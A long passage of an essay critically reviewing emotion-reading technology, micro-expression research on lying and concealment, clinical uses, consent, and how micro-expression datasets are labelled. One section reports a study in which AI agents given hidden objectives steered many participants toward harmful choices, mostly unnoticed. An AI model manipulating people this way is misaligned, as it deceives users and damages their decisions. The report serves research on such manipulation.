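If distressed surgeons did make more errors, patients would have a strong claim to protection, and the hospital would have to weigh that claim against Marie's privacy. Prégent would let the hospital expose surgeons' feelings if it could show that nothing less would keep patients safe. Otherwise she wants a private or confidential check rather than an alert everyone can see.

MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports in *When surgeons wear AI* (2026) that one of its professors, Olivier Oullier, presented a system in July 2026 that monitors a surgeon's stress and attention. He developed it with an orthopaedic surgeon. A surgeon might welcome such a tool if only she saw the readings, but resent it if her employer saw them.

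Another of Prégent's scenarios is less convincing. An interior minister apologises on television after a teenager dies in a knife attack. Viewers point their phones at the screen, an app shows "remorse (10%)", and commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons. Prégent says that a public apology is partly a ritual, and that officials who face many deaths cannot feel each one afresh. But if people understand the ritual, it isn't clear why the score should matter to them. Most adults know that a shop assistant's smile is part of the job, but it still makes shopping more pleasant.

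Prégent considers the objection that customs would adapt to the technology. She replies that whatever replaced apology would be a different practice, because people could no longer take responsibility for a position before they fully felt it. Her reply is partly a prediction about behaviour, which is hard to test without the machine. It seems most plausible between friends and partners, who often care whether an apology comes with the right feeling.

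### From a feeling to a changed choice

The manipulation objection is about how someone uses knowledge of another person's feelings. For example, an online shop might detect that a customer is lonely, infer that she will pay for reassurance, change its message or price, and sell her something she would otherwise have refused. The manipulation succeeds only if every step works, and the evidence that one step works may have little to do with hidden feelings.

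The scientific dispute is mostly about one step, detecting the feeling. A manipulator needs less accuracy at that step than a border officer. Barrett told Scientific American that software that is only better than random is informative when it combines many people's reactions, but treacherous when it judges individuals. An advertiser addressing a million people may profit from a small average improvement without caring which of them the software misread.

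There is some recent evidence that a vulnerability such as mild depression can be inferred from a person's face. Particle News' *AI analysis flags subtle facial cues tied to mild depression study finds* summarises a study that Eriko Sugimori and Mayu Yamaguchi of Waseda University published in August 2025. They analysed ten-second videos of 64 Japanese undergraduates introducing themselves. Five facial action units were associated with higher scores on a depression questionnaire. In a separate group of 63 students, raters found those with mild symptoms less expressive and less likeable.

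The videos show that a face can carry some information about a vulnerability, at least in a small group. But the students were introducing themselves and weren't told to conceal anything, so the videos don't establish that a face reveals hidden feelings. A correlation across 64 students also doesn't measure how often software would be right about an individual student.

The most useful evidence for the later steps comes from an experiment on conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to help, a manipulative agent had a hidden objective, and a third agent had a hidden objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. Each participant considered three hypothetical problems, either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional,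 such as handling a conflict. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to the agent.

On the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent, 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one. On the financial problems, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. For the neutral agent, the paper reports 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but the difference is large either way. Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. At least three quarters of those in each manipulative group found their agent helpful, and on the emotional problems fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

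This is good evidence that a conversation with a hidden purpose can change what people say they would choose. Nobody was spending real money, so the effect on actual purchases could be smaller. The agents also had no camera or pulse sensor, so they could learn about a participant's feelings only from what the participant chose to tell them.

The experiment provides less evidence about tailoring a message to a feeling. The agent with tactics appealed to pleasure in 45.8% of its responses to emotional problems and 29.8% of its responses to financial ones, where it used more diversion and urgency. But it was adapting to the type of problem, which doesn't require detecting anything about the person. The tactics also made almost no difference to how often participants switched.

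Sabour and colleagues tested whether several traits made people easier to sway. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches on the financial problems (P = 0.03), but because several traits were tested, one result at that level is weak evidence that an agent could find vulnerable people and exploit them.

A reading of someone's face might add as little to the effect of a hidden motive as a set of psychological tactics does, or it might add a lot by letting the agent choose a tactic to suit the person. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent a true reading of a participant's feelings, a false one or none, and comparing the choices that follow. They would need a separate experiment to study charging people different prices, since these agents only recommended options.

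The worry about manipulation is therefore well founded, but the best evidence for it so far has little to do with concealed emotion, and a ban on emotion-reading cameras would not have protected any of these 233 people.

### The clinical case

The best argument for inferring concealed emotions comes from suicide prevention. *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment* (Gratch, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversation with a mental health professional. Many survivors of near-lethal attempts who were in treatment at the time also say they hid their intentions. Software that could alert clinicians to false denials might save lives, which is a far better reason to infer concealed emotions than marketing is.

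Gratch and colleagues tested whether face and head movements can provide such a warning. They analysed 66 young adults, half of whom had engaged in suicidal behaviour in the past year and half of whom had no history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Clinical interviewers asked them about suicide by video call, and software measured both people's facial and head movements during the first three minutes. A classifier identified 19 of the 33 suicidal participants from their own movements, compared with the roughly 16 expected from a coin toss. It identified 27 from the interviewers' movements.

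The second result is intriguing, but the interviewers heard the answers, so their facial expressions may have been reactions to what participants said. The suicidal participants had also already reported their behaviour in a screening survey, and people who deny being suicidal may behave differently.

In a three-month follow-up of 28 suicidal participants, how often the interviewer had smiled was associated with suicidal behaviour and the severity of suicidal thoughts, but the interviewers' own ratings of risk were not. If larger studies confirm this, clinicians might learn something from software that monitors them instead of their patients, which would raise fewer objections.

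Chen and Luo (2023) address concealment more directly in *Catching Elusive Depression via Facial Micro-Expression Recognition*. They want to use negative micro-expressions to diagnose people who hide depression behind a cheerful manner. They tested the idea on 255 clips of 26 volunteers from CASME II, a dataset of people watching emotional films. Their best models sorted the clips into four groups with about 71% accuracy, and the most promising one correctly labelled 12 of 14 negative clips.

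None of this tested whether the method can recognise depression. Of the 69 clips in the negative group, 63 showed disgust, four sadness and two fear. A moment of disgust at a film is a poor stand-in for an illness that lasts weeks or years. Chen and Luo also say their method protects privacy, because it can work from the eyebrows and lips without sending a whole face to anyone. That helps to hide the patient's identity, but not the feelings she was concealing.

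More accurate software could still make the clinical problem worse, because patients have reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a survey in which 70% of therapy clients who had concealed such thoughts said they feared the practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. Secretly reading patients' faces would increase the threat, and some patients might stay away from the clinic. The survey suggests a simpler remedy, changing what happens to patients who disclose suicidal thoughts.

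In some of the most promising medical uses, the patient isn't trying to hide a feeling. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* suggests that continuous measurements of heart rate, sleep and activity might reveal growing distress before the person recognises it. Prégent gives the example of people with dementia who can no longer reliably say that they are frightened or in pain. These patients would probably want somebody to notice. The objection that the technology overrides a person's wish to hide a feeling is much weaker for them, although somebody else may have to consent on their behalf.

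### Whether people can refuse

Prégent thinks consent can justify only narrow uses, where the person's agreement is informed and specific and they can withdraw it. Someone who agrees to a reading is controlling what others learn, but in her view nobody can validly agree to give up the general ability to manage how they appear, because apology, friendship and teamwork depend on everyone having it.

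One of her own scenarios suggests that this goes too far. Alfred wears glasses and a watch that sense his feelings, because he wants to manage his stress. At dinner with friends, his phone shows "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is speaking, and two other guests see it. Prégent argues that Alfred's consent can't make this acceptable. Yet she proposes to fix it by dropping the notification and letting him look up his results in private, while the devices go on reading him as before. If that is enough, the harm came from other people seeing the result, and Alfred was free to consent to the sensing itself.

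Research participants can give real but incomplete consent. Gratch and colleagues told participants that the recordings were for checking answers and training, because people might behave differently if they knew the true purpose. They revealed that purpose at the end and let participants withdraw and have the video deleted. This is defensible in a study, but a clinic could not honestly do the same with every patient. It would have to tell patients in advance, and those who wanted to hide something could then try harder, so results from people who did not know what the camera was for may not carry over to clinics.

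An employee who is allowed to refuse monitoring may still agree to it because she fears her manager would wonder what she is hiding. Even a willing employee reveals more than she intends. Prégent gives the example of Marie, a surgeon whose monitoring at work inevitably monitors her as a divorcing parent too. Tools used in the clinic can also easily be adopted in the office. Waseda University suggests that the method from the student videos could monitor psychological well-being in "employee wellness programs". A doctor who detects early depression has a duty to help the patient, but an employer could use the same finding to decide whom to promote.

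It is hard to see how a suspect in custody could consent freely, because she cannot leave and the police may treat a refusal as suspicious. If she declines to answer questions, reading her face and pulse would still take from her something close to the answer she refused to give. Patients on a locked ward are in a similar position if the staff who ask for their consent also decide when they can go home.

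Prégent is less worried about airports, where screening is brief and has a narrow purpose, and where passengers and guards don't have a relationship that depends on tact. She thinks travellers might validly consent in return for a faster queue, but admits that the need to travel puts pressure on them. Whether that pressure is tolerable depends on the alternative. The traveller at the border would have a real choice if a second queue took about as long, and an officer there asked the same questions without a camera and drew no conclusion from her choice.

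## Experiments on whether suppressed emotions show on the face

Ekman and Friesen set out the leakage account in 1969, but according to Matsumoto and Hwang, no one published a peer-reviewed study measuring micro-expressions in people who were lying until decades later. Two psychologists in Canada, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke, did much of the early counting of micro-expressions.

### Posed faces

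In *Reading Between the Lies*, Porter and ten Brinke (2008) showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures. Participants responded to some with a genuine expression and to others by faking an emotion, keeping their faces neutral, or masking one emotion with another. The researchers then examined 697 expressions frame by frame, each lasting about five seconds on video.

The researchers counted a micro-expression whenever an emotion appeared for between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second. About 22% of participants showed at least one, but only 2% of the expressions contained one. No micro-expression involved the whole face. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2013) point out in *How Fast are the Leaked Facial Expressions* that only one occurred while a participant was trying to keep a neutral face, the purest case of suppression. Some of the others appeared during genuine expressions,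 when the participant had nothing to hide.

Longer-lasting traces of emotion were far more common. At least once, every participant showed an emotion that did not belong in the expression they were trying to make. These traces usually lasted more than a fifth of a second and were more frequent when people masked an emotion than when they showed it openly. This is reasonable evidence that people cannot fully control their faces, but weaker evidence that they felt the emotion that showed, because someone who poses badly on request can also produce an expression that doesn't fit.

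Porter and ten Brinke's group later repeated the experiment with 1,711 expressions and with pictures that varied in emotional strength. Strong emotions were harder to mask than weak ones, as the leakage account predicts. But Burgoon reports that only a quarter of participants showed even a partial micro-expression, and none showed a complete one. The prediction held for longer expressions, while micro-expressions still did not distinguish genuine displays from deceptive ones.

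### Remorse and pleas for missing relatives

Posing for a camera involves little risk, so the group next studied more realistic deception. According to PsyPost, 31 Canadian undergraduates described real things they had done wrong, with either genuine or feigned remorse. Those feigning remorse showed a wider range of emotions, and UBC Okanagan quotes ten Brinke as saying that they were more likely to show anger and contempt. Matsumoto and Hwang report that micro-expressions occurred in fewer than 20% of the accounts and did not distinguish genuine from feigned remorse.

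*Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) examined footage with much higher stakes, in which 78 people pleaded on television for a missing relative's return or for information about the case. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the relative's death, on evidence such as the victim's blood, phone records and security video. Coders who did not know who was guilty classified the upper and lower face separately in 74,731 frames.

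Fifty-two of the 78 people appealed directly to the missing person, a supposed kidnapper or the public. This appeal was the guilty people's main lie. The table shows how many people in each group displayed each sign during the appeal.

| Sign during the direct appeal | Genuine pleaders (of 26) | Deceptive pleaders (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-expression in the upper face | 3 | 2 |
| Micro-expression in the lower face | 5 | 4 |
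| Micro-expression across the whole face | 2 | 0 |
| Surprise in the upper face | 5 | 15 |
| Happiness in the lower face | 6 | 13 |
| Sadness in the upper face | 11 | 6 |
| Sadness in the lower face | 10 | 4 |

Micro-expressions were about as common in innocent people as in killers. The only two pleaders with whole-face micro-expressions were innocent, and their expressions showed sadness. They had no reason to hide it, so even a whole-face micro-expression can occur without concealment.

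The longer expressions did differ between guilty and innocent pleaders. Ten Brinke and Porter suggest that the guilty tried to imitate grief but could not raise only the inner corners of their brows, so they raised the whole brow, which looks like surprise. They attribute the smirks to satisfaction at the death or to nervous laughter, but concede that one cannot tell the source of an expression from the expression itself. Because nobody knows what the pleaders felt, the footage does not establish that the guilty faces revealed a particular hidden emotion.

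The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to lying. Most of the deceptive pleaders were appealing for a spouse or partner, while nearly all the genuine ones were appealing for a child, a parent or another relative. Men made up about three quarters of the deceptive group and half of the genuine one. Husbands and mothers may well behave differently on television even when both tell the truth.

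Ten Brinke and Porter built a statistical model from two facial signs of lying and two verbal signs, which were using fewer words overall and using more tentative words. The model classified 90.4% of the 52 pleaders correctly, but they tested it on the same people they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new people.

### The mock checkpoint

Matsumoto and Hwang suspected that these studies had found so few micro-expressions because a fifth of a second was too strict a limit. They tested longer limits in their mock-checkpoint experiment, where 40 of 77 participants were hiding a plan to take a $100 cheque. The participants, 41 European Americans and 36 Chinese immigrants, stood to earn between $20 and $100. On average, they rated the consequences of being judged a liar at 5.75 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the stakes felt moderate.

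The table shows how many people displayed at least one negative expression of each duration while answering the three questions that required the would-be thieves to lie. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if liars and truth-tellers were alike. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups' average number of expressions, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large.

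| Duration | Truth-tellers (of 36) | Liars (of 40) | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.20 seconds | 0 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.38 |
| Up to 0.30 seconds | 0 | 4 | 0.051 | 0.65 |
| Up to 0.40 seconds | 0 | 12 | <0.001 | 1.21 |
| Up to 0.50 seconds | 3 | 19 | <0.001 | 1.02 |
| 0.50–6.00 seconds | 14 | 33 | <0.001 | 1.15 |
| Up to 6.00 seconds | 15 | 36 | <0.001 | 1.43 |
| Under 1.00 second (added afterwards) | 10 | 33 | <0.001 | not reported |
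| 1.00–6.00 seconds (added afterwards) | 7 | 15 | 0.083 | not reported |

The most striking result is at 0.4 seconds, where 12 liars and no truth-tellers showed such an expression. The liars also showed more negative expressions on the questions they had to lie about than on the others, while the truth-tellers' increase was too small to be reliable. This comparison makes it less likely that the liars simply had more expressive faces.

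The effect sizes are somewhat inflated. They match a calculation that divides by the simple average of the two groups' standard deviations. The usual formula, which pools the variances, gives effects that are still large, about 0.83 at 0.4 seconds and 0.87 at 0.5 seconds.

Testing many duration limits raises the chance of a false positive. Matsumoto and Hwang analyzed negative and happy expressions separately at six limits, making twelve analyses, and happy expressions never made a difference. These analyses compared the average number of expressions, and the p-values for negative expressions were 0.004 at 0.4 seconds and 0.003 at 0.5. Dividing the conventional threshold of 0.05 by twelve gives 0.0042, so both results narrowly remain significant under a strict correction. The two results are not independent, though, because every expression shorter than 0.4 seconds also counts at the 0.5-second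 limit.

The measurement raises more serious doubts. Matsumoto and Hwang, who both work for the training company Humintell, did the coding themselves, though they didn't know who was lying. They coded in real time and reported how often they agreed on the emotions, but not on the durations. An error of a tenth of a second could move an expression from one row of the table to another.

The experiment also only weakly supports the idea that brief expressions are special. Expressions longer than half a second separated the groups too, and the best classification, 77.6%, came from a one-second limit that the researchers added after seeing their results. Perhaps the liars had more negative expressions of most lengths. If suppression was cutting the liars' expressions short, a larger share of theirs than of the truth-tellers' should have been brief. The averages imply that about 30 of the liars'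 92 negative expressions lasted half a second or less, compared with 3 of the truth-tellers' 21. The difference is in the expected direction, but 21 expressions are too few to be confident about it.

The findings are even less useful for naming a hidden feeling. About nine of the liars' 30 brief expressions were of fear, nine of contempt, and four each of anger, disgust and sadness. Liars reported more guilt, fear, embarrassment, contempt and disgust after the experiment than before, but by then they had also been through the theft and two more interviews. Matsumoto and Hwang did not report whether the people who felt afraid were the ones whose faces showed fear.

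Matsumoto and Hwang call the study exploratory and warn that grouping the negative emotions together can exaggerate differences. They want anyone replicating it to register the hypotheses and analyses in advance.

### Why the duration limit matters

The 2% figure from *Reading Between the Lies* is evidence that micro-expressions are rare only if the limit on their duration is a fifth of a second. Some of the slower traces in that study might also have counted under the half-second limit, which raised the count at the checkpoint from one person to 22.

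A longer limit risks counting ordinary short expressions as micro-expressions. Matsumoto and Hwang's main evidence for a half-second limit is research on felt smiles, most of which lasted between two thirds of a second and four seconds. Ekman and colleagues later lowered the bottom of the range to half a second and extended it to other emotions, but Matsumoto and Hwang say the reason for the lower figure was not clear. Because the limit is based largely on smiles, it may not be a good guide to how long other unconcealed expressions last, such as brief annoyance.

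Yan and colleagues tried to determine by experiment how long micro-expressions last. They asked 22 adults to keep a neutral face through 17 video clips, most of them emotional, and told them they would lose five yuan for each visible expression. A camera filmed them at 60 frames per second. Afterwards the participants watched their own recordings and pointed out movements that had nothing to do with emotion. Two people showed no expressions. The others produced more than 1,000, of which 109 lasted half a second or less. Only 12 or 15 lasted a fifth of a second or less (the paper gives both numbers).

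The researchers fitted a curve to the 109 durations, found that 95% of it lay between 169 and 503 milliseconds, and concluded that half a second was a suitable upper limit. But they had discarded all expressions longer than half a second before fitting the curve, so this method could hardly have produced a much higher limit. The experiment does show that the old limit excludes most of the short expressions people make while trying to keep a straight face. It cannot show what duration separates concealed expressions from ordinary ones, because none of the participants were free to react.

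Yan and colleagues also suggested using the onset, the time an expression takes to reach its peak. Another 35 expressions reached their peak within 260 milliseconds but lasted more than half a second in total. If a leaked expression is one that appears before the person can stop it, a fast onset may be a better sign of leakage than a short duration. But the onset times of these 35 followed a different pattern from those of the other 109, so they may be a different kind of event.

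### Tests since 2018

A direct replication of the checkpoint experiment is hard to find, and the nearest later tests changed both the setting and the method. *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2021) used clips of 16 contestants on the American game show *The Moment of Truth*, who answered embarrassing questions for up to $500,000. Each contestant had already answered the same questions in a polygraph test, and the results determined which answers counted as lies. Software measured the action units associated with fear.

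The researchers reasoned that liars would cut short their expressions of fear, and reported that action unit 20, a movement that stretches the lips, was briefer when contestants lied. But the questions grew steadily more personal and a lie ended the game, so each contestant's lie was their answer to the last and most intrusive question they faced, which makes it hard to separate the effect of lying from that of the question. The clips of lies also averaged 7.8 seconds, compared with 105.5 for true answers, which makes total durations hard to compare.

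Shen and colleagues also trained software on 12 contestants and tested it on the other four. It labelled 85% to 87% of the video frames correctly. But about 94% of those frames came from true answers, so a program that labelled every frame true would have done better. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.01 to 0.08, where zero means no better than chance.

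*Lie to my face* (2021) reports an experiment that used electrodes to measure facial muscle activity directly. Brief activity in facial muscles indicated lying, but the muscles involved differed from person to person and changed as people told more lies. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the company that licenses the electrodes. If the finding holds, faces may contain some information about lying, but not in a fixed set of expressions that a border officer could look for.

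### What observers can see

A real sign is useful to human observers only if they can notice and interpret it. Untrained observers in *Reading Between the Lies* detected deceptive expressions only slightly better than chance, and those in the follow-up on emotional intensity did no better than chance.

LaPalme and colleagues gave viewers the harder task of naming the hidden emotion. Actors recalled times when they had felt one emotion and displayed its opposite, such as joy to hide sadness or anger to hide contentment, and acted them out in 97 clips of five to seven seconds. Viewers chose both the displayed and the hidden emotion from a list of 17 plus neutral. On an index where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.54 for getting both right. Viewers scored 0.81 on clips in which actors openly expressed an emotion without words, but they had to name only one emotion for those.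 Some concealed clips were much easier than others. The actors were re-creating concealment, so these results may not apply to people with something real to hide.

Training can improve people's ability to recognise micro-expressions. In *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* (2021), Döllinger, Laukka and colleagues randomly assigned 67 people to practise on micro-expressions, on longer expressions with sound, or on an unrelated memory task. After three weekly sessions, the micro-expression group had improved much more than the others at naming micro-expressions, but no more than the others at recognising emotions in face and voice together or at picking up patients' emotional cues.

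Being able to name an expression in a training clip also doesn't mean that someone can tell when a person is lying. The Paul Ekman Group's *Micro Expressions Training Tool* takes about 75 minutes, and the company recommends it to police and security staff who need to detect deception. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool* (Jordan and colleagues, 2019) compared people trained with the tool, people given bogus training and people given none. Each participant judged whether the speakers in five videos were telling the truth. The trained group did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Five videos per person is a coarse test, but Döllinger and colleagues cite another experiment in which training also did not improve lie detection.

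Matsumoto and Hwang take a more favourable view in their commentary on *Electrophysiological Evidence Reveals Differences between the Recognition of Microexpressions and Macroexpressions*, citing studies in which people who were good at reading micro-expressions were also better at detecting lies. This correlation doesn't show that teaching people to read micro-expressions improves their lie detection, since perceptive people may be good at both. *Sitting in Judgment* (2021) reports that more recent evaluations found no link.

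Ten Brinke and Porter describe a day's training workshop that had a much better result. A group of psychologists improved from 46.4% to 80.9% at telling genuine pleaders from deceptive ones. But the trainers had taught them the signs found in the *Cry Me a River* footage and then tested them on videos of the same pleaders, so the psychologists might have done much worse with other people.

### An experiment that could settle the question

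None of these studies combined a comparison between people hiding a known feeling and people free to show the same feeling, precise timing of their expressions, and a check of those expressions against what each person felt. A better experiment would randomly assign participants to four groups, which would watch either a disgusting or a harmless film and either try to hide any reaction or react freely.

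The researchers would register their predictions, sample size and duration limit before starting. Coders with no stake in the outcome would time every movement frame by frame, without knowing which film the participant was watching or what instructions the participant had received. Publishing all the durations would let critics try other limits. Participants would rate their emotions privately after each scene, because someone hiding disgust from a camera might also hide it from an experimenter. A second measure of feeling would help check those ratings.

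If the leakage account is right, brief flashes of disgust should be most common among people who felt disgust at a film and tried to hide it. If people who watched the same film without hiding their reactions showed just as many flashes, a flash would be weak evidence of concealment. If people straining to keep still through the harmless film showed as many, the effort of controlling the face would explain the flashes better than a hidden emotion.

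Such an experiment would need many more participants than most earlier ones. Suppose 22% of people hiding disgust showed a micro-expression, about the share in *Reading Between the Lies*, and 10% of those free to react did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 145 people in each group, nearly twice the number in Matsumoto and Hwang's whole experiment.

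## How datasets of hidden emotion are made and labelled

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2023) recruited 671 people in China for the dataset described in *DFME*, more than enough to compare concealed emotions with open ones. But they wanted examples for training software, so they told every participant to hide their reactions. Without a group that was free to show emotion, researchers can't use the dataset to determine whether concealment caused the thousands of brief facial movements it contains.

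Software that recognises micro-expressions learns from short video clips, each with a label such as "disgust". During training, the program adjusts itself until its answers mostly match the labels. Researchers then test it on other labelled clips, counting an answer as correct if it matches the label. If the labels are wrong about what people felt, neither training nor testing will reveal the error.

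For the earliest datasets, volunteers watched micro-expressions and imitated them. Researchers rarely use those clips now, because someone who poses a quick scowl may not be angry. Later datasets contain spontaneous movements and differ mainly in what motivated people to hide their feelings.

### Films and a still face

Most researchers show participants emotional films and ask them to keep a neutral face. *CASME II* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2014) used 19 film clips, including a tooth extraction, a scene from a horror film and someone beating a pregnant woman. Eighteen of the 35 participants had to keep a neutral face throughout, while the other 17 had to suppress an expression only when they noticed it. The researchers hoped to capture both the complete and the squelched expressions that Ekman and Friesen had predicted. Twenty-six participants supplied usable footage.

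Participants also need a reason to hide their emotions. For *SAMM*, Davison, Lansley and colleagues (2018) offered £50 to whoever hid their emotions best. They also used a questionnaire to choose films likely to affect each person, and watched from behind a one-way mirror because they thought participants would be less at ease with an observer in the room. Zhao and colleagues instead made anyone who repeatedly showed obvious expressions fill in a long, tedious questionnaire.

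All but 15 of DFME's 671 recruits showed at least one micro-expression, compared with about 22% of participants in *Reading Between the Lies*. DFME's longer duration limit for micro-expressions explains part of this difference, and so does the amount of footage, since each DFME participant watched about 20 minutes of film.

The main advantage of films is that participants don't have to speak. Ben, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Video-based Facial Micro-Expression Analysis*, object that when researchers ask people to lie aloud, talking moves the face and contaminates the recordings. But someone watching a film has nobody to deceive. She hides her disgust only because a researcher asked her to, and if she fails, she loses a chance at £50 or has to fill in a questionnaire.

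Participants in these studies also suppress their emotions by keeping their faces blank, rather than masking them with a different expression. The datasets therefore contain few examples like the traveller at the border, who smiled to hide her fear.

### Mock crimes and public video

The CAS(ME)3 dataset includes participants being interrogated about a mock crime, a method meant to come closer to real concealment. *A Third Generation Facial Spontaneous Micro-Expression Database with Depth Information* stresses the method's "high ecological validity", or resemblance to real life. The dataset's official page, *CAS(ME)3*, lists 1,109 micro-expressions, but a breakdown by Zhao and colleagues shows that only 166 came from the mock crime, which involved 31 people. The other 943 came from 100 people watching films, the usual method.

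The coders of CAS(ME)3 labelled 16 of those 166 mock-crime clips positive, which contradicts the common belief, stated by Ben and colleagues, that lying tasks can never produce happy micro-expressions. This fits Burgoon's point that liars sometimes enjoy themselves, although a positive label doesn't prove that these participants did.

Other researchers collect video that already exists. MEVIEW contains clips of poker players just before cards are revealed, and of people facing hard questions in television interviews. According to *A Survey of Automatic Facial Micro-expression Analysis* (2018), most of the clips came from YouTube, and one person who had trained with Ekman's Micro Expressions Training Tool labelled them. The collection is tiny, with published counts ranging from 29 to 40 clips. The camera often cuts away, and it rarely films a player from the front.

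NaME contains 506 clips of 106 people, gathered from online videos. *Trimodal Context-Aware Micro-Expression Recognition in Real-World Conversations* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced TriCoME, which draws on seven online matches of Werewolf, a game in which players hide their roles and accuse one another. TriCoME pairs each micro-expression with the sentence the player was speaking and with what came just before it. Two datasets from 2025, *MELDAE* and *MMED*, also use conversation, and *MMED* adds recordings of people's voices in high-stakes exchanges.

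Public video offers more realistic stakes than lab recordings, but researchers know less about what anyone felt. When researchers show someone a horror film, they know what she was watching and can immediately ask her how she felt. A poker player on YouTube may have thousands of dollars at risk, but researchers can only guess whether he was afraid, excited or bored.

The table compares the main datasets. "People" means everyone the researchers filmed, including those who showed no micro-expression.

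| Dataset | Situation | People | Micro-expressions | Frames per second | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC (2013) | Films | 20 | 164 | 100 | Video, some near-infrared |
| CASME II (2014) | Films | 35 | 247 | 200 | Video |
| SAMM (2018) | Films | 32 | 159 | 200 | Greyscale video |
| DFME (2023) | Films | 671 | 7,526 | 200–500 | Video |
| MMME (2025) | Films | 75 | 634 | 150 | Video, brain activity, heart, sweat, breathing, skin temperature |
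| CAS(ME)3 (2022) | Films | 100 | 943 | 30 | Video and depth |
| CAS(ME)3 (2022) | Mock crime | 31 | 166 | 30 | Video, depth, voice, heart, sweat, breathing |
| MEVIEW (2017) | Poker and interviews | 16 | 29–40 | 25–30 | Video |
| NaME (2025) | Online video | 106 | 506 | Not given | Video |
| TriCoME (2026) | Werewolf games | 16 | 191 | About 30 | Video, sound, transcript |

DFME has more than twice as many micro-expressions as all the others together. At 30 frames per second, a movement lasting a fifth of a second fills only six frames, so misplacing its start by one frame changes its measured length by a sixth. The realistic datasets generally use slower cameras.

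A few related datasets record micro-gestures, small body movements such as touching the neck or rubbing the hands. iMiGUE, from 2021, uses tennis players' post-match press conferences and treats a win as the sign of a good mood and a loss as the sign of a bad one. This label is usefully independent of the gestures, but a player who has just lost may also be relieved that the tournament is over.

### Building MMME

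To make *MMME*, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing collected 320 clips from the internet and asked 20 people to rate them. They chose 42 of these, each about a minute long, with six for each of seven emotions. Each of the 75 participants then watched the clips while wearing sensors on the scalp and body. After each clip, the participant had 25 seconds to report an emotion and rate its valence and arousal, and then watched a neutral film for 30 seconds to calm down.

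The researchers had noticed that participants stopped controlling their expressions after a while, even when they knew it would cost them part of their pay. So an experimenter watched each face live and flashed a reminder on a small second screen whenever the participant's control slipped. The reminders kept participants suppressing their expressions, but also put new pressure on them. A participant who frowned after a reminder may have been annoyed by it rather than by the film.

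Two certified coders then went through the recordings frame by frame. They counted an expression as a micro-expression if it lasted no more than half a second or reached its apex within a quarter of a second of onset. The second condition admits some expressions that last longer than half a second. CASME II and DFME used nearly the same rule.

In nearly 80 hours of recordings, the coders found 634 micro-expressions, about eight an hour. They also found 2,841 ordinary expressions, more than four for every micro-expression, although the participants were trying hard to keep still and were reminded to do so. These ordinary expressions were shorter and weaker than usual. This agrees with Porter and ten Brinke's finding that imperfect concealment mostly shows in movements longer than micro-expressions.

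The rate of micro-expressions seems to depend heavily on the laboratory. Per hour of watching emotional films, MMME yielded roughly a dozen and DFME, judging by the length of its films, about 33. The MMME figure is approximate because the paper gives conflicting totals for how many times participants watched a clip (2,814, 2,890 and 4,200), none of which equals 75 times 42. Even so, the two teams' rates apparently differed by a factor of two or three, although they used similar films and nearly the same definition. The cause could be the cameras, the coders, the reminders or the participants.

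MMME's micro-expressions lasted 0.389 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.097 seconds. If the durations follow a bell curve, only about 3% were short enough to meet the older definition of a fifth of a second or less.

The coders recorded a lowered brow, action unit 4, in 357 of the 634 micro-expressions, far more often than any other movement. The paper's text lists three other movements as the most common, but its table of counts contradicts this. The participants were concentrating on keeping their faces still, and concentration alone can lower the brows, so nobody can tell how many of the 357 lowered brows came from an emotion.

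### From a movement to an emotion

Before they label any emotion, coders decide which movements to keep. For CASME II, Yan and colleagues began with nearly 3,000 facial movements and kept 247. They removed swallowing, habitual movements and anything else they judged unemotional, along with movements that were too long or too faint to time. This makes sense for training software, but a camera at a border would record the unemotional movements too. Because the coders removed them, CASME II can't show how often a brief movement reveals an emotion.

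The coders next write down the action units and choose an emotion. In CASME II, raised cheeks or lip corners suggest happiness, and raised brows suggest surprise. A wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip, or a lowered brow with tightened eyelids suggests disgust. Because micro-expressions are usually partial, the coders also consider which emotion the film was meant to produce and what the participant reported.

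A participant's facial movements, the film she is watching and her own report can point to different emotions. She might lower her brow and tighten her eyelids while watching a man torture a dog, then say afterwards that she felt sad. The movement suggests disgust, but 75% of the people who rated the film chose anger. Yan and colleagues say they took all three sources into account, but their published criteria don't rank them.

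None of the three is reliable on its own. Ben and colleagues' scheme for their MMEW dataset lists action unit 14, which tightens the corners of the lips into a dimple, under both fear and sadness, and raised inner and outer brows under both surprise and sadness. A viewer may not feel the emotion a film is meant to evoke. Only half of CASME II's raters chose fear for its clip from *Final Destination*.

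Only self-report uses the person's own account of what she felt, and its quality depends on when and how she is asked. SMIC's labels are based on what participants said about the films. One answer about a film lasting a minute or more may not describe the third of a second in which a participant's face moved. Zhao and colleagues instead replayed video of each participant's face, stopped at every movement and asked what she had felt within about a second and a half before or after it. This is the best method in any of these datasets, but someone who has just seen herself wrinkle her nose may conclude that she must have felt disgusted.

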